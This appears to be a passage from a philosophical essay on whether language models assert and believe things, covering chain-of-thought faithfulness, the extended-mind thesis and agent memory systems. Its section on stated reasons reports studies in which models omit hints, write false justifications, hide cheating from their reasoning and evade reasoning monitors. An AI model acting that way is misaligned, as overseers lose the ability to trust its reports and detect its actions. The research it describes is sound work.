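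The complaint about readers partly applies to models. They explain things differently to a child and to a specialist, and they sometimes keep silent by refusing a request. But they usually have little to go on except what the user types, so someone who falsely claims to be a nurse may get an answer meant for nurses. Socrates also wanted speakers to fit their speech to the listener without changing what they hold to be true, whereas models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

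The complaint about self-defence is the hardest to assess. Models can argue for what they have written and reply to objections that no one has made before. They may also give up a well-established claim under pressure alone. But a person with sound opinions might give in as easily, so the more basic issue is whether a model is defending a view of its own. A model that argues for one side of a case can usually argue for the other if the user asks, as a competent lawyer can. A sceptic would say that the lawyer, unlike the model, also has a personal view of the case, which we could ask for outside work.

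### Whether a model can assert anything

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they put words together according to probabilities and without regard to meaning. By Brandom's standard, this comparison no longer fits very well. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a current model can infer that a scarlet thing is red and coloured, reject the claim that it is green all over, and say what would count as evidence of its colour.

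Besides handling inferences well, players in Brandom's game take responsibility for what they say, and it is much less clear that a model does this. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. They think that a model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, and that a model trained further for accuracy may meet the first but still fails the second.

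The sanctions need not be severe. If a colleague repeatedly gives you wrong information, you can complain, stop trusting them, or warn other people. The colleague has reason to care about this, which helps keep people careful. A user can stop trusting a chatbot too, but it is not obvious that this harms the chatbot. Its developers may use complaints to train a later version, though this looks more like repairing a product than holding a speaker to account.

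One might object that people can make assertions when nobody can sanction them, for example in an anonymous letter or on their deathbed. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that such people are still the kind of being that others can sanction, and that they learned to make assertions among people who did sanction them. The requirement is therefore about a speaker's general capacities rather than each occasion. It still has the awkward result that two systems could give identical answers, with the same accuracy, while only one of them asserts anything.

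Perhaps the company that runs the chatbot is making the assertions. A Canadian case from 2024 supports this in law. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. The company had to answer for the chatbot's words, much as Plato thought a written text needs its "father" to defend it, although the passenger wanted the company to honour the words rather than defend them.

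This works for a chatbot that gives out a company's own policies. It works less well when a model answers a question about medieval history, since the company may have no view and may have warned users not to rely on the answer. In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) reject the ideas that chatbots merely speak for somebody else and that users only pretend chatbots assert things. They propose a category of "proto-assertion", based on how children learn to assert. A toddler who says "doggy gone" has told us something, although nobody would expect the child to defend it fully.

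The proposal fits the mixed evidence well, but the comparison with children is imperfect. Toddlers are weak at inference, yet they already live among people who will remember what they say. A model may give reasons far better than a toddler and still have no standing among other speakers to lose. It is also unsettled whether that standing would belong to the model or to a single instance of it.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

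Asking people for their reasons is useful partly because their answers are supposed to explain why they hold their views, but a model's answers may not do this. Anthropic researchers showed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by studying how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

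Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic researchers tested two models on questions that came with hints about the answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

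Leaving out a cause is different from inventing a reason. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whose work Exame also describes, showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% therefore probably understate how faithful the models' reasoning is, but they show that readers could not have learned about most of the hints from it.

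Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes about it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that when researchers penalised models in simple artificial settings for admitting in their answers that they had cheated, the admissions also disappeared from the models' written reasoning, which was not penalised. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, and reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. This suggests that the model relies on its written reasoning when a problem is difficult, as a person relies on rough notes, and that the reasoning is less informative when the model could manage without it.

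Even a full statement of reasons can mislead its reader. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or given the number of cases. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses.

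People are also worse at explaining their own choices than they suppose. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 12% of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

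In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain the choice. People noticed at most 26% of these swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. One man praised the earrings of a woman he had rejected, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

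Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) then tried the same thing with moral and political opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on a trick clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two statements after people had marked how far they agreed, leaving a false record of their opinions on those two. When the researchers went through the answers with them, 69% of people accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view. About half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

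These experiments show that people can hold an opinion, and defend it at length, while being wrong about what led them to it. If having an opinion required knowing its real causes, people would have far fewer opinions than they think they have. The experiments do not show that people and models are equally unreliable. The hints were part of the text the models were working from, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think about the order of the stockings, and the experiments with photographs and questionnaires deliberately tricked people.

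Brandom's account can allow for this, because it depends on whether speakers will defend or withdraw a claim, not on whether they know what caused it. A person who invents a reason afterwards is still committed to it, and a critic can attack it. Invented reasons are therefore less harmful than they first appear, provided that the view then depends on them. Suppose the doctor says that the patient must be allergic because of the childhood rash, and a colleague shows that the rash belonged to the patient's brother. A doctor who meant the reason seriously should become less confident. Researchers can test a model in the same way, by removing the reason it gave and checking whether its answer changes.

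## When a notebook or memory file is part of a believer

A notebook's owner can answer an objection by defending an entry or crossing it out, which the notebook cannot do. If the owner also relies on the notebook for everything that other people keep in their heads, the entries start to seem less like records and more like the owner's beliefs. *The Extended Mind* (Andy Clark and David Chalmers, 1998) argued that some such entries really are beliefs, held by the owner rather than the notebook.

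### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, just as the sleeping doctor believes that the patient has an allergy. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

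Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, a critical reply, sets out their argument in steps, which amount to this:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook do the same work in causing and explaining his behaviour as beliefs stored in his brain would.
2. Beliefs stored in his brain are among his mental states.
3. Anything that does the same work as one of a person's mental states is also one of that person's mental states.
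4. So the entries are among Otto's mental states, and his mind extends beyond his body.

Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he checks his notebook. If he believed only that the address was in the notebook until he read it, they reply, explaining nearly everything he does would require a pointless extra step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, and so will walk there instead. Only the notebooks differ, so if the two men already have different beliefs about the museum before reading them, those beliefs are not entirely in their heads.

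Four features of Otto's case make it persuasive:

- **Constant use.** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it contains something relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he reads there without further thought.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

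Clark and Chalmers consider three conditions crucial for a record to hold a person's beliefs: the person consults it regularly, can easily get information from it, and automatically accepts what it says. They are unsure about a fourth, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally or through tampering with their memories. Most records fail at least one of the four. A doctor may check a hospital chart before every prescription, but someone else usually wrote the entries, and a doctor who knows that many penicillin allergy labels are wrong will not accept one automatically. Someone who often says "I don't know" without opening their diary has only a weak claim to believe what is in it. However, Clark and Chalmers allow that a husband who depends on his wife to remember names might have some of his beliefs in her head.

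"The Extended Mind" briefly answers several objections to treating Otto's notebook as part of his mind. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read it in the shower, but Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep. Reading is slower than remembering, but a person with an unusually slow memory would still have beliefs.

### Whether a notebook does the work of memory

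A more serious objection is that entries in a notebook do not affect one another. *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* (Weiskopf 2008) gives an example in which Otto has written on page 10 that the museum is on 53rd Street and on page 20 that builders have demolished it. The second entry does not change the first. Someone with an ordinary memory who learned of the demolition would also stop thinking that the museum café makes a good latte, usually without effort. If this kind of updating is part of a belief's functional role, the entries don't function as Inga's memory does. Counting them as beliefs would also give Otto glaringly contradictory beliefs, and more of them as the notebook grew.

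A defender can point out that people also fail to connect what they know, as Ben did when he drove to the closed bridge. If reading the notebook is Otto's way of remembering, page 10 and page 20 are like two facts he hasn't yet recalled together, and he will presumably cross one out when he notices both. That makes his case stronger than the hospital chart's but still weaker than Inga's, because she often updates her beliefs without recalling the old ones.

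Weiskopf allows that extended beliefs are possible. Otto could check every page whenever he wrote something new, or someone could build an electronic memory that updated itself along with its owner's brain. But Weiskopf objects that hardly anyone keeps a notebook this way, so extended beliefs must be much rarer than Clark and Chalmers suppose.

According to *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, Clark answers the complaint that notebooks are passive by arguing that if part of someone's brain stored information passively, we would still count it as part of their mind. Even if he is right, being part of Otto's mind is not enough to make a notebook entry a belief, because a mind also contains subdoxastic states, which fall short of belief, such as stored rules of grammar.

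Tessa Popple raises a related difference in a student paper. Human memory reconstructs the past and regulates itself, whereas a notebook returns the same words each time. The lack of reconstruction alone seems a poor reason to deny Otto the belief, because Inga would hardly stop believing the address if her memory of it became as fixed as a notebook entry. Regulation matters more, since it includes the updating that notebooks lack. Some later defenders of extended minds, whom *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) calls the "second wave", accept that external aids work differently from the brain and say they complement it. This plausibly explains how notebooks help people think, but it gives less support for calling the entries beliefs, because the original argument depended on the entries playing the same role as memory.

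One could also object that ink has only derived meaning. But many of Inga's thoughts also get their content from public language, and Otto gave this entry its meaning when he wrote it. The objection counts against the claim that the notebook itself has beliefs, which nobody in this debate defends.

### Whether the belief is Otto's

Otto might sincerely say, "I don't know where the museum is, I'll have to look." In *Simply Extended Mind*, Alexander auf der Straße argues that such remarks undermine the appeal to simplicity. We say Otto bought a notebook because he knows his memory is failing, but if the notebook is his memory, that memory is working well. The extended account simplifies the explanation of his walk but makes it harder to explain why he carries a notebook.

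Otto can think, without contradiction, that his brain is failing and that his notebook makes up for it. But Clark and Chalmers treat a readiness to say "I don't know" as a sign that the information is not clearly part of someone's beliefs, so by their own standard an Otto who talks like this is a weaker example than one who says "I've got it here".

Another worry is that Otto learns what he believes by reading his notebook, as an observer could. Clark and Chalmers answer that Otto and his notebook form a single system, so information passing from page to brain is more like remembering than seeing. They mention the Terminator, whose memories appear as text across his field of vision but are still memories.

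Gertler makes the worry more precise by giving Otto a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's. They share one notebook, trust each other's entries completely, and cannot tell who wrote what. On the extended view, they share a single stored belief about the museum, and each can find out what the other believes the same way he finds out his own beliefs. Gertler also imagines somebody replacing Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that puts the museum on 51st Street. Otto doesn't have the copy long enough for it to hold his beliefs, so if he consults it to learn what he believes, he will be wrong.

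When Otto looks up the address, though, he normally wants to know where the museum is, not what he believes. He treats the entry as settling that question, unlike Moran's patient in psychoanalysis, who could report her sense of betrayal but not endorse it. Gertler is right that Otto has no special authority about what is stored, but other people's authority about their own beliefs is limited too. In the experiment with the trick clipboard, most people accepted at least one reversed answer as their own opinion, though nothing was wrong with their memories.

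Gertler concludes that if Otto's notebook has as good a claim to be part of the mind as Inga's memory, perhaps neither is strictly part of it. On this view, only what a person is currently thinking or experiencing belongs to the mind in the sense that matters for the self, and stored beliefs are mental only derivatively. The notebook affects where Otto walks only by causing a thought about 53rd Street. If Twin Otto misread his "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street too.

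This view avoids shared minds, but it implies that the sleeping doctor has no belief about the allergy in the strict sense. The stored address also may not be superfluous, even though it works through a current thought, because it explains why the thought was about that street. Clark and Chalmers object that the view reduces a person to a bundle of passing states. Gertler answers that the states belong together because the same body produces them, as cars can belong together because one factory made them, even though the factory is not a car.

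Miyazono (2016), in *Does Functionalism Entail Extended Mind?*, instead accepts that the entry is a belief but denies that it is Otto's. In this view, the believer is Otto and the notebook combined, much as some of Searle's critics say that the whole Chinese room understands. Mark Sprevak had argued that functionalism absurdly implies that a man who takes a book off a shelf immediately believes something written in it, such as that the star Alpha Centauri A is bigger than the sun. Miyazono replies that only the man and the book together believe it.

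That still sounds odd, and the four conditions already rule out a book that nobody has opened. In Otto's case, the disagreement is partly about what "Otto" refers to. Clark and Chalmers say Otto himself is the combination of a living body and its external resources. If we use the name for the man who would remain if his notebook were stolen, Miyazono's description seems more accurate.

### How an agent retrieves its notes

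Many language models now run as agents, in programs that let them act over many steps and save notes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the saved notes to Otto's notebook. An instance's working memory is the text in front of it, the weights hold long-term knowledge that only training can change, and files hold the rest.

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe one such memory system, Hindsight. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she is allergic to penicillin, and asks in December what she should mention to a new dentist. Retrieval works roughly like this:

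1. After the March conversation, a language model writes the fact as a self-contained sentence, with names and dates. Another model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.
2. In December, the system makes an embedding of the question and searches for notes with similar ones. It also searches for matching words and follows links between notes, such as those that mention the same person. If the question refers to a time, it searches by date too.
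3. The system merges the resulting lists. A note earns 1/(60 + *r*) for each list it appears in, where *r* is its position. A note that comes first in one list and third in another scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, while a note that comes first in only one list scores about 0.016.
4. A further model compares the question with each of the best candidates and puts them in a final order.
5. The system copies notes into the prompt, starting from the top, until it reaches a length limit. The main model then writes its answer.

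An allergy recorded in the file may still have no effect on the answer if the search doesn't retrieve it or the prompt has no room for it. People also sometimes fail to recall things they know.

### Whether agents meet the four conditions

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) apply Clark and Chalmers's conditions to agents and interpret constant and easy access largely as a matter of speed. Reading from a store inside the agent's own program takes about 100 microseconds, while reading from one on a distant server takes about 110 milliseconds, a delay that adds up if the agent consults the store at every step.

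In one experiment, a user planning a trip gave an agent five requirements, which scrolled out of the text the model could see. With neither notes nor instructions to keep repeating the requirements, four models from the GPT-5 family recalled none of them. With a fast store, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 on average. The store had lost nothing, but the agents had saved the same requirement several times in different words. They then searched the store only once and read just eight notes, so duplicates crowded out the rest. When the program silently blocked duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5. These agents had easy access to their notes but did not use them constantly, and Khan and Lipizzi accept that such a store is not yet part of the agent's working memory.

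They think a second agent did better. It had to decide which of 24 security alerts to investigate, 12 of which repeated earlier ones, and its program checked the notes before each investigation. With the fast store, it repeated no investigations. When each check took an extra 110 milliseconds, none could finish within the program's limit of 100 milliseconds of checking per turn, and the agent investigated an average of 7.2 of the 12 repeated alerts.

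This shows that speed can determine whether an agent uses its notes, but not that speed itself matters to belief. Clark and Chalmers say a person with a slow memory still has beliefs, as long as the information arrives when needed. Khan and Lipizzi also acknowledge Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa's objection that a resource may only be supplying a mind with information, however closely the two are connected. Khan and Lipizzi's claim is about the role the store plays, so it will persuade only people who already think that role determines whether the store is part of the mind.

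Agents may ignore their notes when they seem to know the answer already. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, look things up in paged stores with a two-level index. It answered every question correctly when the entries were plain numbers, but only 27% when they were 200 encyclopedia facts. In most of the encyclopedia attempts, it used up its tokens without opening a page of facts and kept generating answers from what it had learned in training. It got all the 200-entry questions right with a simpler index, so the familiarity of the facts was only part of the problem. The newer GPT-5.4 made no errors with random strings, but Mainen reports no results for it on the encyclopedia.

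An agent like this resembles a version of Otto who sometimes feels sure of an address and leaves without checking his notebook. It might count as believing its notes about a user's allergies, which the weights could not contain, but not its notes about chemistry. It may also miss a conflict between its notes and its weights, since it has to read a note to notice one.

An agent can read a note without accepting it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that agents must consider where a memory came from, because something an agent observed itself deserves more trust than a report from an unknown agent. The developers of Hindsight say that it marks summaries that don't yet reflect newer facts, so that the agent can check the facts before relying on them. This checking violates the condition of automatic endorsement, if the condition is read strictly. But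 an agent that accepted every note would be easy to fool, and people sometimes double-check their memories too. The condition is more reasonable if it only requires an agent to accept notes it has no reason to doubt.

It remains unclear how an agent should change its mind when its notes, summaries and weights all bear on the same question. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that AGM, the standard theory of belief change, deals with sentences, but much of what an agent retains is not stored as sentences. Correcting a note doesn't change the weights, so the agent may give the old answer again whenever its search misses the note.

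### What happens when someone copies the file

Suppose a company copies one agent's memory file to a second agent, which consults the file constantly and trusts it. The second agent then meets every condition except past endorsement, and Clark and Chalmers leave open whether that condition is necessary. If it isn't, the second agent could acquire thousands of beliefs without having considered any of them. It seems better to say that copying gives the agent information, which becomes a candidate for belief once the agent comes to rely on it.

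Some notes that are true in one agent's file become false when copied into another's. One of Latimer and colleagues' examples is "I recommended Yosemite National Park to Alice for hiking." This is false in the second agent's file because that agent recommended nothing. A note that Alice works at Google is just as true in either file. A note that begins "I think" records the first agent's opinion, which the second agent may not share.

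After a memory file is copied, correcting one copy leaves the other unchanged, so the two agents can come to disagree. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) instead describes a whole organisation sharing one memory. A single correction then reaches every agent that reads that memory, as it would reach both Otto and Ingo. On Miyazono's view, there would be many believers sharing one part, and each would also include the text its own instance was working from.

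### Separate stores for facts and opinions

Hindsight, as Latimer and colleagues first described it, kept facts and opinions apart. It had four stores:

| Store | Example |
|---|---|
| World | Alice works at Google in Mountain View |
| Experience | I recommended Yosemite to Alice |
| Observation | A neutral summary of what is known about Alice |
| Opinion | Python is better for data science, confidence 0.85 |

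To form an opinion, the system retrieved relevant notes and had a language model answer a question in a style set by 1-to-5 ratings for scepticism, literalism and empathy. The model then picked out any opinions in the answer, rewrote them in the first person, and gave each a confidence between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a trusting and empathetic agent concludes that remote work is good because it gives people flexibility, while a sceptical and detached agent concludes from the same facts that remote work makes consistent performance harder.

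When a new fact arrived, the system looked for opinions that mentioned the same people or things, or had a similar meaning. A language model then classified the fact as supporting, weakening or contradicting each opinion. A supporting fact raised the opinion's confidence score by a fixed step α, a weakening fact lowered it by α, and a contradicting fact lowered it by 2α, with the score kept between 0 and 1. With a step of 0.15, an opinion at 0.70 would rise to 0.85 after one supporting fact, or fall to 0.40 after one contradicting fact.

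This partly answers Weiskopf's objection, because a new entry could change old ones without anyone rereading them. But the rule gave a weak supporting fact the same effect as a strong one. The system could also count a rumour twice if the rumour was stored as two separate facts. Doyle's program avoids this by tracing each reason to its origin. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) adds that when a single score falls, the system cannot reconstruct why.

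Other designs keep more of the history. *Eywa* (2026) stores the original evidence unaltered and links each derived belief back to it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes Nous, a system that might give a probability of 0.87 that someone works for one company and 0.08 that they work for another. Its main entries record how these probabilities changed and on what evidence. Such numbers can look more exact than they are. *Belief Memory* (2026) warns that its system's scores are for ranking and updating notes and are not calibrated probabilities, so claims scored at 0.8 need not be true 80% of the time.

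The published tests of Hindsight barely examined its opinions. Latimer and colleagues used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories, and had another language model mark the answers. A model with 20 billion weights got 39% right when it received the full history as text and 83.6% with Hindsight. The questions mostly tested factual recall, so the researchers set the agent's style to neutral and kept the style's influence low. They did not test whether the agent's opinions stayed consistent or changed sensibly with the evidence.

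Hindsight's developers later removed the opinion store. Version 0.4.0, announced in *Agent memory that learns*, merged opinions and summaries into a single kind of "observation" that lists its supporting facts instead of a confidence score. If a user who loved the programming tool React switches to its rival Vue, the observation mentions both the old enthusiasm and the change. The developers argue that an agent can then explain why it believes something as well as how strongly. Upgrading deleted all opinions, and the system built new observations from the stored facts. If the deleted entries had been the agent's beliefs, it would have lost them, like Helton's person struck by lightning, without encountering any evidence against them.
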